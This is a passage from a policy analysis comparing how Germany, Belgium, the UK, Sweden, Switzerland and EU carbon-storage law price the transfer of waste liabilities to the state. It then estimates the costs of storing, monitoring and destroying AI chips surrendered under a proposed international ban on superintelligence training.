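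The long timetable gives Jackson's concern some weight. The UK expected to dispose of spent fuel from new reactors between about 2075 and 2140. If the ceiling rises only with general inflation, costs growing 1.7% a year faster than inflation would reach it by 2075. At the 1.97% that German operators assumed, they would reach it in about 2067, before any of this fuel went underground. Until the additional cost alone passed the ceiling, taxpayers would still be better off than if nobody had built the reactors. That cost would have to rise fivefold, which would happen in about 2091 at the German rate.

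The government expected the repository to be open after 30 years, so waiting until then would let it base the price on actual construction costs. But the date for setting the price depends on when the power station starts up, so if the repository is late, the government might have to rely on estimates again. The method includes a fallback price in case there is still no site.

The operator must also have the money when payment is due. The separate fund and the five-yearly revisions reduce this risk, because the operator should save more whenever the expected price rises. The cost to the operator is small because the savings have many decades to earn interest. Even at the ceiling, the government's illustrative figure is between £0.33 and £0.71 per megawatt-hour.

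### Sweden and Switzerland keep the bill open

Sweden also charges a fee on nuclear electricity, but it uses its power to change the fee. Every three years SKB, the nuclear companies' waste management firm, submits a new estimate of all future costs. The Swedish National Debt Office reviews it and proposes new fees and guarantees, and the government decides. The fees pay for dismantling the reactors as well as for disposal.

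In 2025 the average Swedish fee was 0.08 kronor per kilowatt-hour, according to SKB's *Funding*. That was roughly eight times the old American fee, which did not cover dismantling. The Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?* lists separate terms for each reactor company.

| Company | Fee in 2025 | Guarantee for fees not yet paid, SEK billion | Guarantee for unexpected costs, SEK billion |
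|---|---|---|---|
| Forsmark | SEK 0.056 per kWh | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| Oskarshamn | SEK 0.084 per kWh | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Ringhals | SEK 0.100 per kWh | 8.9 | 19.3 |
| Barsebäck | SEK 370 million a year | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Barsebäck pays a fixed sum because its reactors have closed and it has no electricity to charge for.

The guarantees come to about SEK 81 billion, of which SEK 57 billion is for unexpected costs. This part serves a similar purpose to a risk premium, but the companies keep the money unless those costs arise. The Swedish Nuclear Waste Fund held about SEK 83 billion at the end of 2024, and SKB puts the remaining cost from 2027 onwards at SEK 151 billion. The fund and the guarantees together would roughly cover that cost even without further fees or investment returns, although the guarantees are promises from the parent companies rather than cash.

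Regular reviews are most useful when investments do badly. The Swedish Nuclear Waste Fund reports a real return of 4.72% in 2024 but an average real loss of 1.93% a year over five years. At that rate, 100 kronor would have shrunk to about 91 in real terms over the five years. The government can make up such a loss by raising the fee.

This works best while the reactors have many years left. If the estimated cost rises by SEK 10 billion and the reactors will generate another 500 billion kilowatt-hours before they close, raising the fee by SEK 0.02 per kilowatt-hour covers the increase. If they will generate only 100 billion more, the fee has to rise by SEK 0.10, which would more than double the 2025 average. The guarantees matter most when the reactors are close to shutting down, because a company with little electricity left to sell may not be able to pay for a late increase.

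Switzerland reviews its costs every five years and requires nuclear operators to cover one another. This requirement protects taxpayers well if a single badly run company fails, but much less if electricity prices collapse or the country suddenly closes all its reactors, because every operator would then be short of money at the same time.

Both systems make the companies bear the risk of rising costs that the state would otherwise bear. Operators cannot know their final bill, and a bad review can force them to contribute more in a year when they are already making losses. Swedish parent companies must provide large guarantees, which may make it harder for them to borrow for other projects. Swiss operators also bear part of the risk that a competitor fails. These burdens explain why Engie was so keen to have a final price in Belgium.

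### Carbon storage sites must prove themselves first

Companies can inject carbon dioxide into deep rock, such as an old gas field, to keep it out of the atmosphere. Somebody has to watch the site for leaks long after injection stops. Directive 2009/31/EC, the EU's law on carbon storage, requires the state to take over eventually, but only after a test.

Article 18 allows the transfer only if all available evidence indicates that the site will contain the gas completely and permanently. To show this, the operator must report that the gas is behaving as modelled, that there is no detectable leak and that the site is becoming more stable. The operator must also seal the site, remove its injection equipment and make the payment that Article 20 requires. At least 20 years must normally pass after closure, but the authorities can agree to a shorter period if they are convinced that the gas is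 secure.

Until then, the operator remains responsible for monitoring and repairs. If gas leaks, the operator must also surrender emission allowances, the tradable permits that companies in the EU need for their greenhouse gas emissions. It must provide financial security before it starts injecting and maintain it until the transfer. This gives the state some protection if the company fails while the site is still being tested.

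The waiting period for carbon storage gives the state information that nuclear regulators lacked when they agreed to their transfers. Germany and Belgium check whether each package of waste meets the acceptance criteria, but neither can yet observe how a repository performs. A carbon storage authority can compare 20 years of measurements with the operator's predictions, and a site that behaves unexpectedly stays with the operator.

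Under Article 20, the payment must cover at least the expected cost of monitoring the site for 30 years, and the authorities can take the site's history into account when they set it. If monitoring costs €1 million a year, 30 years of it costs about €20 million today at a 3% discount rate. If a million tonnes of gas later escaped and allowances cost €80 a tonne, the state would have to surrender allowances worth €80 million and also pay for any repairs. The minimum payment is therefore enough only if the evidence of containment is right, so a state that wants a margin for error has to ask for more.

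The state must also recover costs from the operator after the transfer if the operator was at fault. Fault includes supplying deficient data, concealing information, negligence, deliberate deceit and failing to take proper care. This rule is a useful addition to a final price, because the operator knows its site better than the government does and might otherwise gain by hiding a problem. An operator that was not at fault is still protected, since the state cannot demand more money merely because costs have risen. But the state has to prove the fault decades later, and it can recover money only if the company still exists.

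Nobody has yet tested these rules over a full cycle. The law dates from 2009, so the normal waiting period alone rules out a transfer before 2029.

### The arrangements compared

For the American entry, the table describes the contracts for existing reactors.

| Arrangement | When the price becomes final | Who bears overruns | What can reopen the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, storage and disposal | At the transfer in 2017 | The state | Nothing, once the operator has paid the premium |
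| Belgium, storage and disposal | At signing in 2023 | The state, for the agreed volume | Extra volume or new types of waste |
| United States, disposal | As utilities pay the fee on each kilowatt-hour | The state, unless it raises the fee on future electricity | A fee review, or lawsuits if the state fails to collect the fuel |
| UK, existing reactors | No final price | The state, through its guarantee | A new agreement, as in 2021 |
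| UK, disposal for new reactors | About 30 years after generation starts | The operator up to the ceiling until then, and the state afterwards | Reviews of the expected price every five years until the price is final |
| Switzerland | Never | The operator, then the other operators, then possibly the state | A cost review every five years |
| Sweden | Never | The operator, with guarantees from its parent companies | A fee review every three years |
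| EU carbon storage | At the transfer, normally at least 20 years after closure | The operator before the transfer, and the state afterwards | Fault by the operator |

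## Do these transfers subsidise the companies that made the waste?

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on subsidies, classed both the German transfer and the Belgian package as state aid and approved them, so in legal terms both were subsidies. Whether taxpayers lost money is harder to say, because it depends on how likely the companies were to fail before the last bills came due and on what else the governments could have demanded. The risk of bankruptcy is a good reason for a state to take cash early, but a much weaker reason to release the company from paying more later.

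### The case against the transfers

A transfer replaces the company's unlimited liability with a fixed payment. If the repository then costs twice as much as expected, the extra bill goes to taxpayers who may never have used the electricity. In effect, the state has sold the company insurance with no limit on claims and no end date. Private insurers do not offer such a policy, so there is no market price for judging whether the company paid enough.

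The policy covers two risks, low investment returns and higher costs than planned, and the state can protect itself reasonably well against only the first. Belgium's consultants, Compass Lexecon, argued that Hedera, the Belgian waste fund, could buy bonds that mature when its bills fall due. According to the European Commission (2025), they calculated that only 13% of the costs, before discounting, would arise after 50 years, the term of the longest Belgian government bond. Bonds are imperfect because most pay a fixed number of euros while construction prices rise, so Belgium expects Hedera to hold shares and property too. But no investment reliably pays out when a repository costs more than planned. Any subsidy therefore comes mostly from the state protecting the companies against higher costs.

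Critics in Germany objected to the release itself. Irrek points out that the German price relied partly on a very rough 1997 estimate for a repository at Gorleben, which he considers technically unfeasible, and left out problems that experts had already foreseen at the interim stores. He would write the polluter-pays principle into law, as Finland and Sweden do, and require full disclosure of how the money is calculated, collected, invested and spent. Von Hirschhausen and his colleagues also wanted a public fund, but with a permanent top-up obligation.

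Belgium's regulator for nuclear provisions objected to the price. It wanted a lower discount rate for the distant future, which would have made Engie pay more. A higher price would have met the regulator's objection but not Irrek's. In Brussels Signal's *Belgium takes over entire nuclear fleet from Engie in surprise move* (2026), a critic of the state's later plan to buy all of Engie's Belgian reactors objected that nobody knew the price, and that a government without enough money for pensions could suddenly afford old power plants.

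### Why cash can be worth more than a larger promise

Defenders of the transfers reply that the state was never certain to receive the full amount. If an operator goes bankrupt, the state has to deal with the waste anyway. Germany argued to the European Commission that, without the transfer, financial trouble at the operators might have forced it to cover the full cost (Kraev, 2017, *EC Clears Creation Of €24 Billion Public Fund For Handling Radwaste*).

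An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a company owes 30 and offers 24 in cash to settle the debt. If there is a 30% chance that it goes bankrupt and pays nothing, its promise is worth only 21 on average, so the state gains 3 by taking the cash. The general formula is:

**value of the promise = amount owed × (1 − chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default)**

The result changes quickly with the assumptions.

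| Chance of default | Share recovered after a default | Value of the promise | Better for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 27 | The promise |
| 20% | None | 24 | No difference |
| 30% | None | 21 | 24 in cash |
| 30% | 40% | 24.6 | The promise |

A 30% chance of default over 50 years corresponds to a risk of only about 0.7% a year. The European Commission's final decision on Belgium cites a credit rating of Baa1 for Engie in July 2024, comfortably above junk status. But that rating is little help in predicting whether the company will still exist in 2070, when Belgium plans to start burying its most dangerous waste.

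The promise is worth even less if high costs make bankruptcy more likely. Suppose the bill is equally likely to be 20 or 40, and the company has a 10% chance of default if it is 20 and a 50% chance if it is 40. The average bill and the average chance of default are still 30 and 30%, but the state can now expect to collect only 19. An unlimited duty gives the state less protection against very high costs than it seems to, because those are the costs most likely to bankrupt the company.

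The public may have to pay to dismantle one of Germany's older reactors if its operator cannot, because the 2017 transfer did not cover dismantling. Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear plant operators insolvency could shift dismantling costs German taxpayers* describes the plant, which was sealed in 1997 to let its radioactivity decay. Dismantling cannot begin until at least 2030 and should take about ten years.

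### Taking the cash without releasing the company

Instead of choosing between 24 in cash and a promise of 30, the state could take the 24 and still require the company to pay the other 6 when the bills arrive. With a 30% chance of default, that remaining claim is worth 4.2, for a total of 28.2. Releasing the company instead costs the state that 4.2. The risk of bankruptcy therefore justifies moving the money into a protected fund, but it does not by itself justify ending the company's obligation to top it up.

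Germany charged separately for the release, so it is possible to estimate whether the price was fair. At the German fund's average return, the €6.2 billion premium would have grown to almost €8 billion by the end of 2024. In Awawda and Wimmers's model of a delayed repository, the fund has a gap of €11 billion to €31 billion at that date, even with the premium included. Without the premium, the gap would have been about €19 billion to €39 billion. On these figures, the state would have done better to keep the companies' obligation to top up the fund if it could expect to collect at least 41% of a €19 billion gap, or 20% of a €39 billion gap.

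If the model is right, the companies bought their release cheaply unless they were more likely than not to fail. But the German fund's own forecast implies no gap as long as the fund meets its target return. In that case, the state did well to take €6.2 billion in cash instead of an uncertain claim of about the same value. The state might also have had to wait decades to demand a top-up, when the companies' survival would be less certain. The size of the German subsidy therefore depends mainly on the repository's unknown future cost.

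Governments cannot always get both the cash and a continuing obligation. Germany had a strong position because parliament could legally require the operators to pay the base amount. Belgium had less power to insist on both because it needed Engie's consent to keep two reactors running. If the Belgian price was too low, part of the shortfall paid for ten more years of electricity.

### How the European Commission judged the two deals

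State aid is an advantage that a government gives to particular companies using public resources. The European Commission can approve aid that is necessary for a legitimate goal, suitable for achieving it and proportionate, meaning no larger than it has to be. Approval therefore does not mean that the company paid the full value of what it received.

The European Commission (2017) approved the German transfer on 16 June 2017 and found the aid proportionate to its objective. According to Kraev, it said the main aim was to secure the money in public hands and protect it from changes in the operators' finances, which amounts to accepting the insolvency argument. It also expected only limited distortions to competition.

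The Commission also accepted Germany's discount rate of 4.58%. The EU insurance supervisor's 30-year rate was 1.994% at the time, as Belgium's consultants later noted. Belgium cited this precedent to defend its rate of 3%. The comparison makes Belgium's rate look cautious, but the Commission could equally have been too lenient with Germany, whose fund has so far earned less than 4.58%.

The European Commission examined Belgium's transfer more closely, opening an in-depth investigation in July 2024. It accepted that a transfer was necessary and suitable, but questioned how the two sides had arrived at the €15 billion lump sum. It shared the provisions regulator's concerns about the discount rate. A rate set too high would make both the lump sum and the fee for extra waste too low.

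Another doubt was about how the waste deal combined with the support for the two extended reactors. The reactors' owners have a contract for difference, under which the state pays them when the market price of electricity is below an agreed price and they pay the state when it is above. The contract aimed for a return of 7% a year. Investors usually accept a lower return when they carry less risk, and Belgium had not shown that the 7% reflected the lower risk under the waste deal.

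The table sets out the main doubts and what Belgium did about them before the Commission approved the package in February 2025.

| Doubt in July 2024 | Belgium's response |
|---|---|
| The 3% discount rate might be too high for a final transfer | Kept 3%, and argued that the regulator's own method gave 3.08% with July 2024 bond yields |
| The risk premium might not cover all the risks the regulator had listed | Kept the premium and supplied a detailed breakdown |
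| The payment for extra dismantling costs was still unknown | Supplied the amount the regulator had calculated |
| The 7% target return might ignore the risk removed by the waste deal | Argued that the waste deal helped Electrabel, not the joint venture that owns most of the two reactors |
| A guarantee for the reactors' operating costs could become an unlimited subsidy | Capped it at €2 billion, with exceptions |
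| The reactors had too little reason to cut output when prices were low | Gave an independent energy manager the decision and a financial reason to make it well |

All the changes to the terms concerned electricity. Belgium supplied more evidence on the waste transfer but kept its price and discount rate. EU Reporter's *Commission approves Belgian state aid measure to support lifetime extension*, which reproduces the Commission's press release, lists three safeguards for the waste transfer: a volume limit with a fee for any excess, strict packaging criteria, and Hedera's control of the money. All three were already part of the deal when the Commission raised its doubts.

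World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear extension financing plans approved by EU* reports that the Commission found the aid "limited to the minimum necessary". For the waste transfer, the Commission had asked whether the terms reduced the state's risk of cost overruns as much as possible. It did not require the terms to eliminate that risk, because Belgium has not chosen a disposal site and the cost is still uncertain. The approval is good evidence that Belgium used a defensible method, but it does not show that €15 billion will be enough.

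### What the companies gained

The companies gained certainty about their future costs. After the Belgian deal closed, Engie said it would "no longer be exposed to the evolution of future costs" for treating waste, according to World Nuclear News. In Germany, the lawyers Davies, Kassow and Wilhelm (2017) saw a similar benefit for the operators. They noted that the price reflected the best estimates available, although parliament had not yet chosen a site for the repository.

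Share price changes are hard to interpret as evidence of a subsidy in these deals. A jump on the day of an announcement could mean that investors thought the company had paid too little, but it could also mean that the company's future had become easier to predict, even if the state had lost nothing. Investors also learned the German terms in stages during 2016, and the Belgian announcements of 2023 combined the waste deal with public support for two reactors.

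The companies' willingness to pay is a better sign of whether they are being subsidised. In the earlier example, a company pays 24 to escape a promise that is worth only 21 to the state. That looks like a bad bargain for its shareholders, who would lose their shares in a bankruptcy but would not owe the rest of the company's debts. They might accept because they dislike uncertainty, or because they get something else in return, as Engie did. They might also think bankruptcy is unlikely and expect to pay nearly the full 30. If they are right, the state has overestimated the risk of default and given up a claim worth more than the cash it received.

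### Whether release makes operators less careful

An operator that no longer pays for disposal has less reason to keep disposal costs down. Suppose a contaminated pump costs 50 to clean for reuse or 30 to package as waste, plus another 40 for disposal (invented figures). If the operator pays for everything, it cleans the pump, because packaging and disposal together cost 70. If the state takes over disposal without charging by volume, the operator pays only the 30 for packaging, so it packages the pump as waste. This saves the operator 20 but raises the total cost to society by 20.

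Acceptance criteria do not stop operators from producing unnecessary waste, because a discarded pump meets the criteria if it is well packaged. Belgium charges a fee for volume above a limit, but this discourages extra waste only if the operator expects to reach the limit. In Germany, a company that has paid its premium does not pay more for storage and disposal if its waste volume grows. The German operators still pay for packaging, which gives them some reason to produce less waste, but they ignore the cost of storing and burying it.

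Poor quality is harder to detect than excess volume, because a container may pass inspection and then corrode sooner than expected. The Belgian state now pays for such repairs, so it depends heavily on its checks at the handover and on knowing what each package contains. The Belgian agreement therefore makes training the waste agency's staff a shared goal. The government wanted to secure Electrabel's knowledge before the company stops generating nuclear power (then planned for 2035) and closes a spent fuel store in 2050.

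### Who knows the real cost

Both prices started from the companies' own accounts, which could favour the companies even if the accounts were honest. Under the international accounting standard IAS 37, a company generally records a provision only for a cost that is more likely than not to arise. Suppose a company faces four possible problems, each with a 40% chance of costing 10. It may record nothing for them, although their combined expected cost is 16. A state that takes over the liability at its book value is then paid nothing for taking on these risks. Belgium designed its premium partly to cover costs that the accounts had left out for this reason.

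Operators could also keep their cost estimates low if they expected to sell the liability at the estimated price. The European Commission was less worried about this in Belgium, because the technical plans behind the provisions predated the talks on extending the reactors and international accounting firms had certified the provisions. Belgium's waste agency, which will build the repository, had also estimated its cost and set the disposal fees used in the calculation, which limited the advantage of the operator, Electrabel. Electrabel knew more about the condition of its plants and the waste inside them, but the agreement left it with much of the risk of surprises there. Germany relied more on its operators, because the 2015 audit used their estimates for Gorleben.

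Electrabel and the Belgian government each had a financial interest in the estimate of the reactor extension's extra dismantling costs, and their figures were far apart. In December 2023 Electrabel put these costs at €689.9 million in 2021 prices. The government replied in January 2024 that Electrabel had not provided enough evidence and that the amount should be zero. The provisions regulator consulted the waste agency and the nuclear safety authority, then settled on a figure in between. An independent body with access to technical advice is therefore valuable when only one side knows the work in detail.

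Estimates can also rise soon after a deal. The Brussels Times' *Operator of Belgian nuclear plants may need to spend €3 billion* reports that the waste agency thinks Engie may need almost €3 billion more in provisions for dismantling. If the regulator agrees, Engie will have to provide the money, because the 2023 deal did not cap its dismantling costs. The increase would equal more than a third of the €8.4 billion that Electrabel recorded at the end of 2022 for the tasks it kept. If the state had taken over those tasks at that value plus Germany's 35.47% premium, the increase would have used up almost the entire premium before most of the work had begun.

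## What duties would surrendered AI hardware leave behind?

If governments agreed to take AI chips out of use, somebody would have to record, move and guard them, check that nobody was using them for banned work, erase the data stored with them, destroy some in front of witnesses and dispose of the scrap. Most of these tasks look cheap next to a chip that sold for $25,000 or more. The lasting expense is watching over chips that still work for as long as the agreement holds. One danger is that the custodian might switch them on.

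### Proposals to gather the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In November 2025, its governance team published a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training new AI models with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers used for models near the frontier in mid-2025. Governments would need to know where AI chips are to enforce the ban.

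The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip released in 2022. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and gather all such groups. An appendix to the draft has a longer timeline, in which authorities are expected to locate sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day but have two years to find the smallest groups.

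Chips could be gathered without being confiscated. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had fitted them with cameras and tamper-proof equipment. Groups of fewer than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a shared site, but their owners could keep using them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

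Scher and colleagues also considered destroying all existing chips. A country that broke the agreement would then have to rebuild its chip industry first, which might take a decade or more and give other countries time to react. They decided this was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI, because they think inspectors can monitor the chips instead. Their plan therefore uses destruction mainly for broken or surplus chips, and for countries that leave the agreement. An earlier version of the treaty, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that gathering the chips would also make them easier to destroy if a country persistently broke the rules.

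MIRI was still promoting the plan in May 2026, when its *Summary* (2026) of the agreement presented it as one example of how to prohibit superintelligence. MIRI's March *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements argued that inspectors could use current technology to start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. More advanced methods, such as chips that report their own location, would need further development.

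### Who would pay

Article III of the draft agreement funds the coalition's regular budget through "assessed contributions of members of the Executive Council". At first, the council would have only two members, the United States and China, so they would pay for the central staff, even though the staff would also coordinate inspections in other countries.

The draft is less clear about costs at the sites. Articles V and VII require chips to be declared, moved, monitored and destroyed, but do not specify who pays for this. The appendix suggests that governments could "purchase chips outright", offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate, and buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret. The notes on Article V add that the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Compensation for a chip's lost value is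 separate from the cost of looking after it.

In the German and Belgian nuclear deals, the owners paid the state, whereas most of the payments the draft mentions would go from the state to the owners. Letting owners pay a state to take over their duties would therefore be an addition to these articles. Such payments are easier to justify for chips that stay in private hands and keep earning money than for chips a government has seized.

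Arms agreements divide the costs in two other ways. Paragraph 16 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IV* requires each state to "meet the costs of destruction" of its chemical weapons and of verifying that destruction. The state reimburses the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the convention, for inspections. This gives the state a reason to finish quickly, because it keeps paying for inspections until the work is done.

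That incentive did not prevent delays or cost overruns. The convention set a deadline of ten years, with a possible extension of up to five, and most states with declared stockpiles needed more than ten. The US Army's first estimate for destroying its stockpile, in 1985, was about $1.7 billion. By the time the United States finished in July 2023, more than a decade after its extended deadline, the programme had cost roughly $40 billion. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Local residents also opposed burning the weapons near their homes, and Congress required the army to develop alternatives at some sites.

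The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, gets most of its funding from member states' contributions and does not bill a country with many reactors for each inspection. Members share the cost because each benefits from knowing that the others are complying. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite.

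Both models could apply to chips. Monitoring a working data centre resembles the IAEA's job, because the owner is allowed to continue a legal activity and other countries want reassurance. Destroying surplus chips resembles the chemical weapons programme. But unlike the chemical weapons, which governments owned, most AI chips belong to companies. If the possessor state had to pay, its government would still have to decide how much to recover from the chips' owners.

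### How many chips there are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* attributes about half of them to Nvidia. By coincidence, the combined computing power of all these chips was also about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks about 16 million of those were in operation. The rest had probably not reached a working data centre.

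According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the estimates behind this count could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The figures leave out smaller chip designers and include chips that owners have already retired.

The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the 20 million H100-equivalents grew at that rate during 2026, they would reach about 52 million by the end of the year. The number of chips would rise more slowly because new chips are more powerful. The Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 each had about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100. If that was typical of all new chips in 2026, there would be about 33 million chips at the end of the year.

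Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An agreement involving these five companies and two governments could therefore cover most of the stock.

The remaining chips would be harder to collect, especially those their owners obtained illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The holders of these chips are unlikely to come forward if they must pay a fee to surrender them. This is a serious problem for the polluter-pays principle, because a company can hide a few servers far more easily than a utility can hide a nuclear reactor. Charging at surrender would reward owners who stay silent, so a government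 that wants owners to pay would do better to collect the money earlier, for example when they buy the chips.

### What each task involves

**Inventory and transport.** Governments would have to give the coalition a register of each site's chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They would also need approval for every transfer, with 14 days' notice, and inspectors could watch the move. Suppose a guarded lorry carries 100 servers with eight chips each, and the trip costs $20,000 (invented figures). Transport then costs $25 per chip. At $25,000 each, the average price Epoch AI uses for an H100, the 800 chips would have cost $20 million. Insurance or extra guards could therefore cost much more than the trip itself.

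**Sealed storage.** A chip that is switched off needs a dry building, seals and guards. As a rough comparison, Germany's interim stores for nuclear waste cost about €310 million a year to run. If guarding 20 million chips cost the same, that would be about €16 per chip per year. Chips should be cheaper to store because they do not need radiation shielding or heavy casks, but they might need more protection from theft because they are small, valuable and easy to sell.

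**Monitoring.** The cost per chip depends mostly on how many chips are at each site. The US nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at every commercial plant. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all hours would take about ten people. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $2.5 million a year per site. The table shows the resulting cost per chip at sites of different sizes, and how quickly that many H100s could exceed the draft's limit on training.

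| H100s at the site | Monitoring cost per chip per year | Time to exceed the training limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $25 | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | $250 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | $2,500 | 12 days |
| 100 | $25,000 | 117 days |
| 16 | About $156,000 | 2 years |

Large sites would need more than ten inspectors, so the true difference is smaller. Even so, permanent inspectors at a site with 100 chips would cost as much each year as the chips originally did. This is a good financial reason to move small groups of chips into shared sites, besides the security benefits. If the 20 million chips were held at sites of 10,000, the coalition would need 2,000 sites and $5 billion a year. With 100,000 chips at each site, it would need 200 sites and $500 million a year.

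Cameras, seals and power meters could replace some of the inspectors. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may not sign an agreement they cannot verify, so cutting the checks too far would be risky.

Chips that stay in use also consume electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 all year costs almost $1,000. The owner can pay this from the chip's income. Switching the chip off ends the electricity bill and the income, but somebody still has to verify that it stays off. Monitoring then becomes an end-of-life liability rather than an ordinary business expense.

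**Erasure.** An AI chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Most customer data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) are instead stored on drives in or near the servers. If we assume that servers have one drive per chip and that wiping or shredding a drive in front of a witness costs $20, erasure adds $20 per chip.

The timing of data erasure matters more than the price. A custodian would want owners to erase their drives before the handover, because it could otherwise be responsible for leaked medical records or stolen models. But drives can contain evidence of banned training, so inspectors should examine them before they are erased. The handover rules would need to specify this order. Germany and Belgium set comparable conditions for nuclear waste, refusing packages that arrive without proper records.

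**Supervised destruction.** Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the coalition certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips unsupervised, since they could hide or sell chips and claim to have shredded them. The draft leaves the approved methods to an annex. If a supervised crew with its own shredder cost $5 million a year and destroyed 2,000 chips on each of 250 working days, each chip would cost $10 to destroy, and 40 crews could destroy 20 million chips in a year.

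**Recycling.** The draft bans the sale of parts from destroyed chips unless the coalition allows it. This removes most of the chips' scrap value, because their most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, which was in very short supply in late 2025. Recyclers could still recover metals from the shredded material, and might pay a few dollars per chip or charge a similar amount, depending on the metal content and the cost of safe disposal.

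| Task | Illustrative cost per chip | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | $25 | Once |
| Sealed storage | €16 | Every year |
| Monitoring at a site with 10,000 chips | $250 | Every year |
| Erasure | $20 | Once |
| Destruction with witnesses | $10 | Once |
| Recycling | A few dollars, as a cost or a gain | Once |

Only the storage figure comes from a real programme, which stores something other than AI hardware. The other figures show the likely scale of each cost and should not be treated as price quotes. On these assumptions, moving, erasing and shredding a chip costs $55, while monitoring it for one year costs more than four times as much. Even if the estimate for destruction is ten times too low, shredding a chip would be cheaper than monitoring it for a year.

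### How chips differ from nuclear waste

| | Nuclear waste | Surrendered AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Resale value | None for most waste | High at first, then usually falling within years |
| Final disposal | Needs a repository that takes decades to build | Possible within days |
| Length of the duty | Set largely by radioactivity | Set by the agreement, unless someone destroys the chips |
| Main danger in storage | Leaks and accidents | Theft or secret use |
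| Money set aside | Provisions built up over decades | No established provisions for this duty |

Chips normally lose value quickly. Computing power per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, so a chip should sell for about half as much after that time. At that rate, a $25,000 chip would be worth about $6,300 after five years and $1,600 after ten. Epoch AI also found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release.

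An agreement could slow this decline. The draft bans research into better AI chips and lets the coalition limit how many new chips factories produce. Without better chips to replace them, the old ones would keep more of their value, and a shortage could even raise their price. Owners would then have more reason to reclaim them, and thieves to steal them. A custodian should not assume that its security costs will fall just because chips have become obsolete quickly in the past.

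Surrendered hardware could become more dangerous even as its price falls. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better software reduces the computation needed for a given level of AI ability threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the reduction would be 243-fold, and a model that would take 16 H100s two years to train today would take them about three days. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting AI research, but the custodian would have to plan for the possibility that the restrictions do not fully work. Nuclear waste does not pose this problem, because research cannot change the rate at which radioactivity declines.

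The custodian might also want to use what it is guarding. This is a smaller problem with spent nuclear fuel, because extracting the plutonium it contains takes a specialised plant. Using stored chips takes only servers, networking, electricity and cooling. A government with 100,000 H100s in a warehouse could connect them and exceed the training limit within hours of switching them on. Even a small theft would matter, because thieves who stole 1,000 chips from a store of a million could exceed the limit in 12 days.

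For this reason, a state that takes over responsibility for chips should not be the only one checking them. Foreign inspectors could hold some of the seals, or the chips could go to a third country, an option the draft mentions for discouraging withdrawals. Storing the chips apart from their servers and network equipment would also help, because putting them back into use would take longer and the preparations would be easier to notice. Each of these measures costs money, and none has a close equivalent in the German or Belgian price for nuclear waste.

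Destroying the chips removes most of these risks at once, so continuing to store them is a choice to keep them available for future use. That strengthens the case for charging the cost of storage to whoever wants the chips preserved, which could be the owner or the government.

Chip owners have had no general legal duty to guard or destroy their chips for an international agreement, so they have not recorded provisions for the cost. Germany could start negotiations with its nuclear utilities from the €17 billion already on their books, but negotiators of a chip agreement would have no such figure. The five companies that hold most of the computing power are large enough to pay for guards and shredders, which weakens the argument for taking a lump sum from them before they fail. Smaller cloud companies are a greater risk, because many have few assets apart from their chips.

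The length of the duty is the hardest part to predict. The draft has no end date, and its restrictions could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving the problems that make superhuman AI dangerous. Agreements without an end date can still collapse, as the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles did in 2019. A custodian could therefore spend 30 years guarding chips it expected to destroy after five, or have to return them much sooner than planned.

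A country's withdrawal could also deliver many chips at once. Under Article XV, a withdrawing country must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, send its large groups of chips to a place the council approves or make them permanently unusable. If a country with 10% of the 2025 stock withdrew, the coalition would have a year to take in or destroy the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. Four of the destruction crews described above could shred that many chips in a year, but the custodian could store them only if it had arranged space and guards in advance.

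## How could the duty to store, monitor or destroy chips be priced?

Based on rough unit costs, a custodian could charge about $130 to destroy a chip within a year, or $590 to keep it in a sealed store for ten years and then destroy it. Keeping the chip in use under inspection for ten years and then destroying it would cost about $3,000. No government has had to price these duties, so the figures are illustrative and rest largely on assumptions. They suggest that each duty needs a different contract. Destruction is cheap and quick, so an owner can safely pay once and have no further obligation. The cost of storage and monitoring depends on how long governments keep the agreement in force.

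### Adapting the nuclear formula

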